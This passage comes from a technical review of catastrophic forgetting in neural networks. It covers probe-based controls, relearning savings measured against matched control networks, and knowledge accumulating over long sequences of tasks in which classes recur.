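On the real data, the gap between the output and the probe mostly closed in relative terms. For task 6, accuracy fell by many more points at the output than under the probe, but both lost nearly all of the gain, so the relative losses were roughly equal. The same was true of later tasks, where the features lost at least as large a share as the output did. The first few tasks were the exception.

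Davari and colleagues' formula leaves out the accuracy of a probe on the untrained network, which makes their results hard to interpret. In one experiment, a network learned half of CIFAR-10 and then the other half, and probe accuracy on the first half fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. That 5.7-point drop is a tenth of the gain from learning the first half if a probe on the untrained network would have scored 29%, and more than half of the gain if it would have scored 75%.

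Research on machine unlearning, which aims to make networks forget, has run into the same difficulty. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one unlearning method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's output accuracy on the target class to 0%, but a probe still scored 54% on that class. Some of that score may not reflect retained knowledge. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) points out that a probe can find a missing class even in a network retrained from scratch without it, because the class resembles others that the network has learned.

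### Networks that skipped the task

A direct way to find the right reference is to train a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network can't have forgotten the missing task, because it never learned it, but it can pick up useful features from the others. Hess and colleagues subtract its probe accuracy from that of the network trained on everything. They call the difference for task j, after training on task i, EXC:

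EXC(i, j) = P(i, j) − P₋ⱼ(i, j)

P₋ⱼ is the probe accuracy of the network trained without task j. If the difference is above zero, the full network has retained something from task j that it didn't learn from the other tasks.

Hess and colleagues also trained two networks for comparison. One learned all the tasks jointly. The other started from scratch and trained only on the last task, for as many steps as the whole sequence takes. The table gives the probe accuracy on four of the tasks at the end of training.

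| Network | Task 1 | Task 6 | Task 11 | Task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all 19 tasks | 74.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the same sequence without the task | 75.2% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Trained on the last task only | 72.7% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| Joint training | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 89.4% |

A probe for task 6 scored 77.7% on the network that had trained on task 6 and 76.3% on the network that had not. The standard errors are 1.6 and 1.3 points, so the difference could be noise. A probe on a network that had seen only five classes, none of them in task 6, scored 74.8% (third row). Nearly all of the 77.7% therefore reflects features that a network learns from almost any photographs.

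Hess and colleagues later reported the difference for each of the first nine tasks, from a new set of runs. Just after training on a task, the full network scored 12 to 23 points higher than the one that had skipped it, about 15 on average. At the end of the sequence, it scored 0.1 to 2.3 points higher, about 1 on average. They consider the errors too large to say whether anything remained. But all nine differences were above zero, so there may be a small real residue, about a fifteenth of what the network had learned from the task.

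*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated part of this work. It tracked probe accuracy on task 5 while a ResNet-18 trained on Split CIFAR-100, and the accuracy quickly fell back to its level before that task. The curve had the same shape even for training images that the network had memorised.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, reach a similar conclusion through geometry. Late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. The points for the current classes span a small region of the feature space, and the output weights come to lie in the same region. Soon after a switch to a new task, the part of the older classes' average features lying inside this region shrank to almost nothing. It became indistinguishable from the corresponding part for classes from future tasks, which the network had never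 seen.

Their theory also explains why some signal can survive, since what remains lies outside the region, where gradient updates for the current task don't reach it. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step, does reach it and multiplies it by (1 − ηλ) per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, about 61% of the signal would be left after 100,000 steps. Turning weight decay off isn't a clear remedy, because the decay also stops the features of the current classes from growing and obscuring the remaining signal.

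The features can be useful for task 6 even when the difference from a network that skipped it is near zero, since 77.7% on five classes is well above chance. The comparison also can't show whether the network kept the features that task 6 shares with other tasks or lost them and learned them again from task 7. Relearning, which lets all the weights change, might detect traces that a probe misses, because a probe detects only what a linear classifier can use.

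*Forgetting by Rewriting* recommends a stricter version of the same control for unlearning. It trains several networks without the data in question, from different random starts, and probes every layer to find the range of scores that networks with no memory of the data produce. A score above this range means that the data left a trace, and a score below it means that the method erased more than retraining would have. Continual learning studies could adopt this control quite easily, though this would require several extra training runs for each task they examine.

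### What the lost features were worth

Losing features that are useful only for task 6 might not matter to someone who doesn't care about task 6. In 2022, some researchers concluded that forgetting and learning good general features were largely separate problems. To test this, Hess and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with an ensemble that can't forget. They saved a copy of the network after every task, and at test time they joined the features of all the copies into one long vector and trained a probe on it. The training was identical in both cases, and the only difference was that the ensemble kept the features that the single network later overwrote.

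They tested the single network and the ensemble on the task that neither had trained on. Between the end of task 1 and the end of task 19, the single network's probe accuracy rose by 6.0 points and the ensemble's by 17.5, from almost the same starting level. A longer feature vector makes linear classification easier, so they also compressed the ensemble's features to the size of the single network's. The ensemble then did slightly worse than before but still far better than the single network. The features that the single network forgot would have helped with new classes too.

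Preventing forgetting doesn't automatically bring this benefit. On the same unseen task, plain fine-tuning scored 24.9 points above the untrained network. Replay with 20 images per class forgot less but gained only 24.7 points, probably because it learned each new task less well. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task and forgets nothing, gained only 19.5 points, since the features it built for one task were of little use for the others. LwF did best of the practical methods, gaining 32.1 points, compared with 36.5 for the ensemble. In a test with task 6 left out, it was also the method that clearly retained something specific to that task.

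Even the ensemble falls short of joint training. The same group investigated why in a newer paper, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026). They randomly divided CIFAR-100 into four equal portions, each containing all 100 classes, and trained a ResNet-18 on one portion after another. After the last portion, they measured probe accuracy on all the classes.

| Network | Probe accuracy |
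|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, one portion at a time | 64.6% |
| Ensemble of the four saved copies | 70.4% |
| Continued training on all data seen so far | 74.3% |
| Joint training from scratch | 75.2% |

Forgetting accounts for nearly 6 of the roughly 10.5 points between the top and bottom rows. Another point or so comes from loss of plasticity, meaning that a network learns new data less well after long training. The remaining 4 points come from what the 2026 paper calls co-observation. A network that trains on one portion of the data at a time can learn shortcuts that work on that portion, and nothing pushes it to learn features that help only across several portions. Saving every copy of the network doesn't recover those features, because no copy ever learned them.

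The 2026 paper illustrates the effect with MNIST. A network learned to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, and then to tell small digits from large ones on noisy images. A probe then tested it on telling odd from even digits in noisy images, which requires combining what it learned from the two tasks. Joint training did better on this test than an ensemble that had kept both sets of features.

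The split between forgetting and co-observation is only approximate. The copies in the ensemble come from a network that was already forgetting, so each may have learned less than a network with perfect memory would have. Hess and colleagues checked this by building an ensemble from networks trained with LwF, and it did no better. The proportions may also differ when each task has its own classes. Still, joint training is a poor baseline for measuring forgetting alone, because the 11-point gap between 77.7% and 89.0% on task 6 includes some knowledge that the fine-tuned network had no chance to learn.

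### What both sides can agree on

Davari and colleagues and Hess and colleagues report broadly similar measurements but describe them differently. Both find that a probe recovers much of the accuracy that the network's own head has lost, so zero-shot accuracy exaggerates the damage to the features. In both sets of experiments, a network that learns a long sequence of tasks by plain fine-tuning ends up with features that are useful for its early tasks. In their 2026 paper, Hess and colleagues credit Davari and colleagues with showing this, but argue that losses of accuracy that look small in percentage points are still harmful.

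However, Davari and colleagues ask whether the final features are good for an old task, while Hess and colleagues ask whether training on the old task made the features any better for it. The first question is the right one for someone who has kept the old data and wants the task working again, wherever the features came from. Knowledge retention, meaning a lasting effect of having learned something, depends on the second, and there the evidence favours Hess and colleagues. Networks trained on their sequences lost most of what was specific to a task within the next few tasks.

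### Early tasks and deep layers

The first tasks in a sequence do look different. For task 1, relative forgetting under the probe levelled off after one or two new tasks, while at the output it kept rising towards 100%. Just after task 1, the full network led the network that skipped it by 23 points, the largest lead on any task, because the other network was still untrained. By the end of the sequence the lead was 0.1 points, so the knowledge that lasted didn't depend on having learned task 1. The first task probably teaches a network to detect things like edges and textures, which every later set of photographs teaches again.

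This matters for the evidence on mild forgetting, much of which comes from tracking task 1. Davari and colleagues' curves for Split CIFAR-100, MiniImageNet and the 200-task sequence all track it, although they report the same pattern for other tasks. Kim and colleagues also tracked task 1, probing a ResNet throughout training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet split into 50 tasks. Representation forgetting grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a narrow band, with a good deal of information about task 1 still available. Without a comparison network that skipped task 1, we cannot tell whether forgetting levelled off because the network kept what it had learned from task 1 or because later tasks kept supplying similar images.

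Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the levelling off, but it doesn't show that anything survives. They prove an upper bound on their drift measure D:

D ≤ μ c R (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest feature vector that the layer originally produced for the old task, and ω is how far the features of the layer below have moved, relative to their size. The factors μ and c are properties of the network and are never smaller than 1. As the network learns more tasks, ω grows and the fraction approaches 1, so the bound approaches μcR, which is at least R. But a map T that sends every new feature to zero already has an error of at most R, so this limiting bound would hold even if the layer had lost all information about its old features.

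Their experiments are more informative about where in the network the loss occurs. Layers closer to the output lost more and lost it sooner, while wider networks took longer to reach the plateau. Davari and colleagues also found the loss concentrated near the output when they probed each block of a ResNet that had learned the two halves of CIFAR-10. The table gives the probe accuracy on the first half. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity between two sets of features from 0 to 1, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

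| Block | Before the second half | After the second half | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Davari and colleagues point out that block 4 lost only 1.1 points under the probe, even though its CKA was very low. Earlier researchers had taken the low CKA in the top blocks as a sign of extreme forgetting. CKA drops when features stretch unevenly in different directions, and a new linear classifier can compensate for that.

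The bottom rows also support a less favorable reading. Block 5 added 5.8 points to what a probe could get from block 4 before the second half, but only 1.1 points afterwards. The top block had lost most of its own contribution, and almost all of the 80.1% that remained was available from block 4. The lower blocks lost little, but they hold general features that the second half of CIFAR-10 would also teach. The same doubt applies to *Accessibility Collapse*, in which the first three of four blocks kept 100% to 104% of their probe accuracy.

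Networks pre-trained on a large dataset start with many general features, and the evidence on whether they keep them is mixed. Lanzillotta and colleagues found negligible feature forgetting in pre-trained networks, even with very little replay. In networks trained from scratch, they found that a small replay buffer was enough to preserve the features, but repairing the output layer took a far larger one. However, they measured forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy, without adjusting for the starting accuracy.

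Hess and colleagues started a network from ImageNet weights and trained it on the MiniImageNet tasks without replay. MiniImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the network began with features that suited every task. A probe scored well at the start, but this advantage disappeared quickly during training. They suspect that the network lost these features and could not relearn them from tasks of only five classes. The two results may differ because of the replay, or because Hess and colleagues trained for 50 passes per task at a fixed learning rate that is rather high for pre-trained weights. Neither paper varied these factors separately.

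## Relearning speed as a test of what remains

Retraining the whole network on the old task might reveal traces that a linear probe misses. Researchers then measure how much training the earlier experience saves. This measure comes from nineteenth-century research on human memory.

### Savings in human memory

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to measure what remains of material that a person can no longer recall. Using himself as the subject, he memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake. After an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he timed how long he needed to learn the same lists again. If L is the original learning time and L_t the relearning time after an interval t, the savings are:

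Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

In an example from Murre and Dros's *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it the next day has saved 5 of the 25, or 20%. Savings are 100% if the person still knows the list perfectly and zero if having learned it before made no difference. Ebbinghaus saved 58% after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and about a fifth after a month. For the replication, one of the two researchers spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists in the same way and got similar results.

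Relearning does not always show savings. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then at 8 seconds, then at 40 seconds again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, and French suggests that the 8-second training had erased what they first learned. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

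People get better at learning syllables with practice, so the second session may be shorter even if they remember nothing of the list. This weakness in the measure matters a good deal for neural networks. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) lists it among the reasons psychologists largely gave up the method. Ebbinghaus dealt with the practice effect by practising for a long time before he began to record results.

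### Sums that a network seemed to have forgotten

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and added a savings test. Their network made 40 passes through 16 sums involving a 1, then 40 passes through 16 sums involving a 2. As in the original experiment, performance on the first set dropped sharply, from 16 correct answers to 8.6 after one pass through the second set and 2.8 after five.

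They then trained the network on a mixture of the old ones and the new threes. If training on the twos had completely erased its knowledge of the ones, it should have learned the ones and threes at the same rate. To check that neither set was easier, they trained a fresh network on the same mixture, and it learned both sets equally well.

The network relearned the ones quickly, getting 12.5% right before retraining, 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. But over those five passes it did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen before, so most of the rapid recovery must reflect its general knowledge of addition or simply how easy the sums were. Savings did appear over the first 25 passes, when the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some effect of the original training had survived.

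Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the severity of the forgetting depended on the strict separation of the training blocks. Children's arithmetic exercises, by contrast, mix new and old sums. In another simulation, they phased in harder sums while phasing out the ones sums. The network still got 91% of the ones sums right 35 passes after it had last trained on them. They cautioned that their simulations and McCloskey and Cohen's were individual points in a very large space of possible models.

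### What to compare relearning with

The threes served as a control because the network was first trained on them while it relearned the ones. Ebbinghaus's formula instead compares relearning with the learner's own first attempt. This can be misleading for a network because the first attempt starts from random weights, while the second starts from weights that other tasks have already shaped.

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught an ordinary image network ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether the picture contained a red object. They introduced one question at a time and kept practising the earlier ones. The second question took longer to learn than the first, but from the third onwards each new question needed less and less training. The network had no memory of the new questions to draw on, so it had become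 better at learning questions of this kind.

Suppose a network needs 1,000 steps to learn task 1 from random weights, then learns nine more tasks and relearns task 1 in 400 steps. By Ebbinghaus's formula, the savings are 60%. Now suppose a twin network starts from the same random weights, learns the same nine tasks without task 1, and then learns task 1 in 450 steps. Having learned task 1 before therefore saved the first network only 50 steps, or 11% of the twin's 450. The twin is a control that never learned task 1. Hess and colleagues used the same kind of control for probing, with networks trained without one task.

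Not all relearning studies include such a control. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small networks on two classes of images, then on two others, then on the first two again, and so on. Each phase ended once the network had held 90% accuracy for five steps in a row. They scored relearning by comparing the lengths of the first and third phases, so their measure includes anything the network learned about images in general in the second phase.

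Ashley and colleagues' result is still useful because they compared four optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) on both retained accuracy and relearning speed. On MNIST, RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the first pair of digits after the network had learned the second, but plain gradient descent gave the fastest relearning. On Fashion-MNIST, every optimiser left accuracy on the first pair below 0.1%, so retained accuracy did not distinguish them, but relearning was still fastest with plain gradient descent. Ashley and colleagues recommend that studies of forgetting between tasks report both measures.

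### One pass after many distractors

Lesort and colleagues designed their relearning test to make forgetting as likely as possible. Task 1 was to tell apart five randomly chosen classes from CIFAR-100. Every distractor task used five other classes and also shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys the relations between neighbouring pixels that a convolutional network depends on. They trained a ResNet on each task until it stopped improving. In some runs they repeated task 1 at regular intervals, such as every five tasks, and in others they never repeated it.

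The researchers measured accuracy on task 1 in two ways. Zero-shot accuracy collapsed between appearances, even when the task returned every five tasks. The second measure was accuracy after a single pass through the task 1 training data, divided by the accuracy the network had reached when it first learned the task, since some sets of five classes are harder than others. Accuracy after the extra pass declined slowly as the distractors accumulated. In the runs where task 1 returned, this accuracy tended to rise, and it rose faster when the task returned more often.

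Lesort and colleagues reason that if the effect of task 1 had been short-lived, accuracy after one pass would have dropped quickly. But they do not report a control network that trained on the distractors alone and then made one pass through task 1. That pass covers 2,500 photographs, from which a network can learn something about five classes it has never seen. So we cannot tell from the height of the curve how much the network retained. If the network reached 80% of its original accuracy and a control reached 60% of that accuracy, about half of the network's original lead over the control would remain, but if the control also reached 80%, none of the lead would remain.

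The shape of the curve is more informative. If the first distractor had erased everything, accuracy would have fallen at once to the control's level and stayed there. A slow decline suggests that the network gradually lost what it had learned. Alternatively, long training on scrambled images might make a network steadily worse at learning from ordinary photographs, in which case the control would have declined too.

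Ordinary photographs could have taught the network general features again, as they probably did in Hess and colleagues' sequences. The shuffled images used as distractors contain no edges or textures, so whatever helped the network relearn task 1 probably came from training on task 1. This could have been knowledge of those five classes or of photographs in general. A second control, trained first on five different classes and then on the same distractors, would distinguish the two.

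The effect of the returns is easier to interpret because it can be compared with runs in which task 1 never came back. Both kinds of run contained the same kind of distractors, but the network that revisited the task did better after one pass. Each return therefore left an effect that outlasted the distractors that followed, although this effect did not appear in zero-shot accuracy.

### Invented facts in a language model

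The most carefully controlled savings experiment to date is in Zhou (2026), *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 576 invented facts, each linking a made-up name to one of eight possible answers. Zhou discarded any fact for which the model already ranked the right answer first. The main results come from 192 facts not used to tune the experiment.

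Each fact went through three training histories in separate copies of the model. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, the copies trained on these statements, along with reworded versions of them:

| History | Statement about the element | Other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Matched exposure | Dalooq's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
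| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The copy with matched exposure was trained on text that contained the name Myrorak and the word zoridium equally often but never linked them. The wrong-answer copy was trained to answer the question about Myrorak's element with the wrong element. Facts rotated through the histories, so Zhou could compare each fact with itself, and differences in difficulty between facts did not affect the comparison.

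Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. At chosen points, Zhou saved the model, retrained it on one old fact at a time using two new sentences that stated the correct answer, and tested it with questions worded differently from the training sentences.

The measure starts from p, the probability that the model gives to the right answer when only the eight valid answers count. Zhou converts this to log-odds:

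L = log(p / (1 − p))

The gain after u training updates is g(u) = L(u) − L(0). Subtracting L(0) removes the head start of a model that still partly remembers the fact. Zhou averages the gain over u = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then subtracts the average gain under matched exposure from the average gain for the learned history. The savings S are the mean of this difference over all the facts:

S = mean(ḡ_learned − ḡ_matched)

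S is in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. After 100 steps of the stream, savings averaged 0.177 nats across three runs (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162) and were clearly above zero in each. Early retraining therefore multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.2 times as large for facts the model had once learned as for facts it had not.

The wrong-answer history tests whether practice at answering a question about Myrorak's element, whatever the answer, would also have sped up learning. It gave savings of −0.002 nats over matched exposure. Zhou warns that this doesn't prove such practice has no effect. The wrong answer may have competed with the right one during relearning and cancelled out a small benefit from practice.

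Zhou also converted the savings into training steps. The learned history reached a 90% probability of the right answer about 0.69 steps before the matched one. Facts the model had never seen in any form took roughly four steps, so the saving is about 18% of the steps needed to teach a fact from scratch. This percentage is not a direct comparison between learned and never-seen facts, because the 0.69 steps come from the comparison with matched exposure and the separate pool of never-seen facts supplies only the denominator. The 0.69 steps also include the learned history's head start, which the log-odds formula removes.

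That head start is the main limitation, because the stream never made the model forget completely. At step 100, where forgetting was deepest, the learned facts were still about 0.4 nats ahead of the matched ones before any retraining, more than twice the savings. When Zhou adjusted for this statistically, the savings remained positive in every run, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolating to facts with no head start. Overwriting the facts at a high learning rate to force deeper forgetting reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, but it damaged the model so badly that it scored at chance on both sets of facts.

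The savings also depend on when they are measured. Right after the model learned the facts, the formula gave −4.89 nats, because a model that already knows an answer has little left to gain. From step 50 to step 400, the savings stayed between 0.16 and 0.21 nats. Within each relearning run, the advantage in probability peaked at about the second update and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth.

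These results all come from one small model, trained three times on facts that have no connection to anything else it had learned. Real knowledge has many such connections, which might make it easier or harder to recover.

### A lost first language

People adopted from abroad as young children often lose their first language completely, but some studies have found that they relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this with speech recognition models of 109 million parameters. In these models, an encoder turns sound into internal features and a decoder turns the features into text. A model trained on one language for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to another.

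In their most detailed example, they trained on German first and then French. To track the loss of German, they joined the changing encoder to the decoder saved at the end of German training, and measured how often it predicted the next piece of text correctly. Within 4,000 updates on French, accuracy fell to 25.9%. The same decoder scored 25.4% when given shuffled input instead of the real audio features, so by then it was guessing from the preceding text alone. As with any old output layer applied to new features, this test cannot show whether the information was lost or rearranged.

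After models had learned German and then French, Plantinga and colleagues trained them on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy. These models needed 14.3% fewer steps (95% CI 12.3% to 16.2%) than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer (95% CI 10.9% to 14.8%) than models that had learned English and then French. These figures imply that learning English first saved less than 2% of the steps compared with learning French alone, so nearly all of the advantage came from having learned German in particular.

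Without those controls, a comparison between relearning German and learning it from random weights would have mixed the benefit of earlier training in German with the benefit of general experience of speech. When the German-first models learned French, they reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer steps than models that started French from scratch. General experience of speech therefore probably contributed more to the savings than earlier training in the same language.

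Plantinga and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible for this advantage. They exchanged groups of encoder layers between German-first and French-only models, briefly trained the altered models on French so they could adjust, and then taught them German. Exchanging the first four of the twelve layers reduced the German-first models' advantage the most. Linear probes gave a similar result. They identified speech sounds from the lost language better than in models that had begun with a third language when applied to the early and middle layers, but not when applied to the layers nearest the decoder.

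The speech model results suggest that early layers can keep something specific to an old task, not just general features that later tasks would also teach. However, the models were trained on only one later language, and all three languages are closely related. The researchers also switched languages well before the models had fully learned the first one. They did remove one possible cause of artificial durability by omitting the usual reduction in learning rate late in training, which would have limited how far later updates could change the early layers.

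### Specific memory, general familiarity and the old data

Savings relative to a matched control show that some effect of earlier training survived later training, but not that the network still stores the answer in a usable form. A network may relearn quickly because its weights are still near a good solution or because its early layers still pick out useful features, and Zhou's experiment does not identify where this advantage comes from. A matched control can show how specific the remaining knowledge is only if its training closely resembles the original training. For example, in a test of what remains of German, a model trained only on French is a weaker control than one trained on English and then French.

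The absence of savings does not prove erasure either, since the result can depend on the length of retraining. Zhou would have found no savings by measuring only after the sixteenth update, whereas Hetherington and Seidenberg's network showed no clear advantage during its first five passes. Measuring at one moment chosen in advance may miss a real effect, while trying many moments and reporting the best one may exaggerate it. Zhou guarded against exaggeration by fixing the comparison at step 100 before running the final relearning tests.

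The percentages are also hard to compare across studies. Murre and Chessa explain that the size of a saving has a clear meaning only if each step of learning adds the same amount, and they find that Ebbinghaus's data fit this assumption well. Networks usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so their savings depend on the accuracy that counts as having relearned the task. The 14% for speech and the 18% for invented facts therefore do not show that one model retained more than the other.

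Both results are consistent with the small or absent differences that Hess and colleagues found with probes after 19 image tasks. The speech models went through only one change of language, and the language model went through only one stream of unrelated facts. These models might have kept less after a long series of tasks that competed for the same features.

Researchers who study machine unlearning can also use relearning tests to check whether a method has removed knowledge or only hidden it.

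Relearning is difficult to use in continual learning because, like training a probe, it requires the old data. Ashley and colleagues argue that relearning speed matters most where limited resources make forgetting unavoidable and the system has to recover quickly. Even then the benefit may be small. Refreshing one of Zhou's invented facts requires sentences that state the fact, and a model never trained on the fact could learn it from those sentences in about four steps.

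## When old data return: accumulation over long sequences

In a relearning test, researchers bring back an old task to find out what the network has retained. Old data can also return on their own, as they do for a robot that works in the same factory every day. Lesort and colleagues cite this robot, news feeds and stock markets as settings where a sequence in which old data never reappear is a poor model.

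They first tested the simplest kind of return, in which the whole task sequence repeats many times in the same order. They used Split MNIST with one output layer for all ten digits, and trained a network on each task until it stopped improving. Accuracy over all ten digits did not build up during the first pass, as is usual for this benchmark, but it rose over later passes with both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam.

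This was a rise in zero-shot accuracy, whereas in the same group's distractor experiment, bringing back the old task had helped only after an extra pass through its data. Training on other digits probably does less damage than training on photographs with scrambled pixels, because digits share many features.

### How SCoLe builds a sequence

Classes can also return at random instead of in a fixed loop. Lesort and colleagues wrote a framework called SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning) that generates such sequences at any length, with classes returning at a rate the experimenter chooses. It starts from an ordinary dataset with N classes. For each task, it draws C different classes at random from all N, and the network trains by gradient descent on images of those classes alone, for one pass by default. The experimenter then tests the network on images of all N classes, without naming the task.

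The chance that a given class appears in a given task is:

ν = 1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 1/(N − 1)) … (1 − 1/(N − C + 1))

Each bracket is the chance that one draw misses the class, given that the earlier draws missed it. As fractions, the product is (N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − C)/(N − C + 1). Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves (N − C)/N, so ν is C/N.

The recurrence interval is the expected number of tasks between two appearances of a class. It equals N/C, where N is the total number of classes and C is the number in each task. With two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in each task, a class returns every 5 tasks on average. In standard benchmarks the interval is infinite because classes never return.

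Whole tasks return far less often than classes. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, so with two CIFAR-100 classes per task, a given class returns every 50 tasks on average, but a given pair returns only every 4,950. (Lesort and colleagues also mistakenly print 4,095.) Over 1,000 tasks, a returning class is therefore nearly always paired with a class it hasn't been paired with before.

The recurrence interval is only an average, and with an interval of 5, a class will be missing from ten tasks in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Lesort and colleagues tried to even out the gaps on CIFAR-10 by making recently drawn classes less likely to come up again, but this made no visible difference. Neither did replacing the random draws with a fixed cycle through all 45 pairs of classes.

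### Accuracy over 500 to 1,000 tasks

The first SCoLe experiment used MNIST, two digits per task, and a small convolutional network with about 22,000 weights. Over the first few tasks, no version of the training accumulated knowledge. Accuracy then rose quickly, and for most versions it reached the level of joint training.

Forgetting also shrank over the sequence. The usual forgetting score doesn't work when classes return, so Lesort and colleagues measured the average accuracy that the network lost during each task on the classes absent from that task.

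Some versions used gradient masking, which stops updates to the output layer from pushing against absent classes. Some also left out momentum, a running average of earlier gradients that optimisers add to each step. With momentum, the first steps on a new task still partly follow the previous one, and Lesort and colleagues suspect that this mixture causes interference. Momentum also makes steps about ten times longer at the common setting of 0.9, so at the same learning rate a network moves further during each task and may forget more for that reason alone.

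Lesort and colleagues found that SGD with masking and without momentum accumulated knowledge across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) at every learning rate they tried. Adam and SGD with momentum could too, even without masking, but they were more sensitive to the settings. The team therefore used masked SGD without momentum for the rest of their experiments. Masking is a method for reducing forgetting, so this isn't quite plain fine-tuning, though it adds almost no computation and stores no old data.

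They then ran six datasets for 500 or 1,000 tasks. The interval in the table follows from the C/N formula.

| Dataset | Classes per task | Recurrence interval | Tasks | Joint-training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 of 10 | 5 tasks | 500 | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 of 10 | 5 tasks | 500 | 89% |
| KMNIST | 2 of 10 | 5 tasks | 500 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 10 | 5 tasks | 1,000 | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 100 | 20 tasks | 1,000 | 40% |
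| Tiny ImageNet | 5 of 200 | 40 tasks | 1,000 | 20% |

Accuracy relative to joint training rose over the sequence on all six datasets. It also rose on CIFAR-10 for four quite different architectures: ResNet-18, Inception, VGG and a vision transformer. Making a ResNet deeper had little effect. If each new task had overwritten the old ones, accuracy over all classes would have stayed near that of a network trained only on the latest task, however long the sequence was.

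### How often a class has to return

Lesort and colleagues varied the recurrence interval by drawing classes from larger or smaller subsets of CIFAR-100, always using 1,000 tasks of two classes each. Larger subsets are also harder to learn, so the researchers divided each accuracy by the accuracy of joint training on the same subset. Accumulation slowed as the interval grew. When classes returned more often than every ten tasks, the networks' final accuracy was more than half that of joint training.

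Classes that return at longer intervals also appear fewer times. Over 1,000 tasks, a class appears about 100 times at an interval of 10 tasks but only about 20 times at an interval of 50. The experiment therefore can't show whether rare classes did worse because the gaps were long or because the network had trained on them less. Lesort and colleagues expect longer sequences to bring the rarer classes closer to joint training.

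In another experiment, each CIFAR-100 class had its own probability of appearing, and each task contained ten classes drawn with those probabilities. The baselines were two hypothetical networks that learn every class to 80% accuracy. One forgets a class as soon as its task ends, so its accuracy on a class that appears in one task out of ten would average about 8%. The other never forgets and stays at 80%. The real network did better than the first but much worse than the second, and its accuracy improved over time only on the more frequent classes.

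They repeated this with ResNets of different widths, trained for one pass per task. The table gives the average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks, grouped by how often a class appears.

| Chance of appearing in a task | Width 1× | Width 2× | Width 4× | Width 8× | Width 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 41.4% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 22.3% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
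| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra width helped most for classes that return every 10 to 100 tasks, raising accuracy from 15.4% to 32.0%. Accuracy was already fairly high for classes that return more often, and extra width added less than five percentage points.

The zeros for the rarest classes are weak evidence of forgetting, because a class expected in fewer than one task per thousand will often never have appeared. Classes with a 0.001 to 0.01 chance of appearing in each task appeared between one and ten times, and even the widest network scored only 1.6% on them, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

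Each class's accuracy is measured only on test images of that class. A network that predicts common classes too often will therefore score higher on those classes and lower on rare ones. Some of the difference between the groups may come from this bias rather than from a difference in retention.

### Longer training and selective replay

Lesort and colleagues varied the number of passes and the batch size in SCoLe over 1,000 tasks on CIFAR-10. The shortest training on each task did not work best, even though it makes the stream of images closer to a random mixture, which might limit forgetting. Extra steps on each task improved overall accuracy up to a point, because the network gained more on the current classes than it lost on the others. Past that point, it lost more than it gained. The best setting also changed with the length of the sequence, so a short benchmark may favour a setting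 that does worse over a longer sequence.

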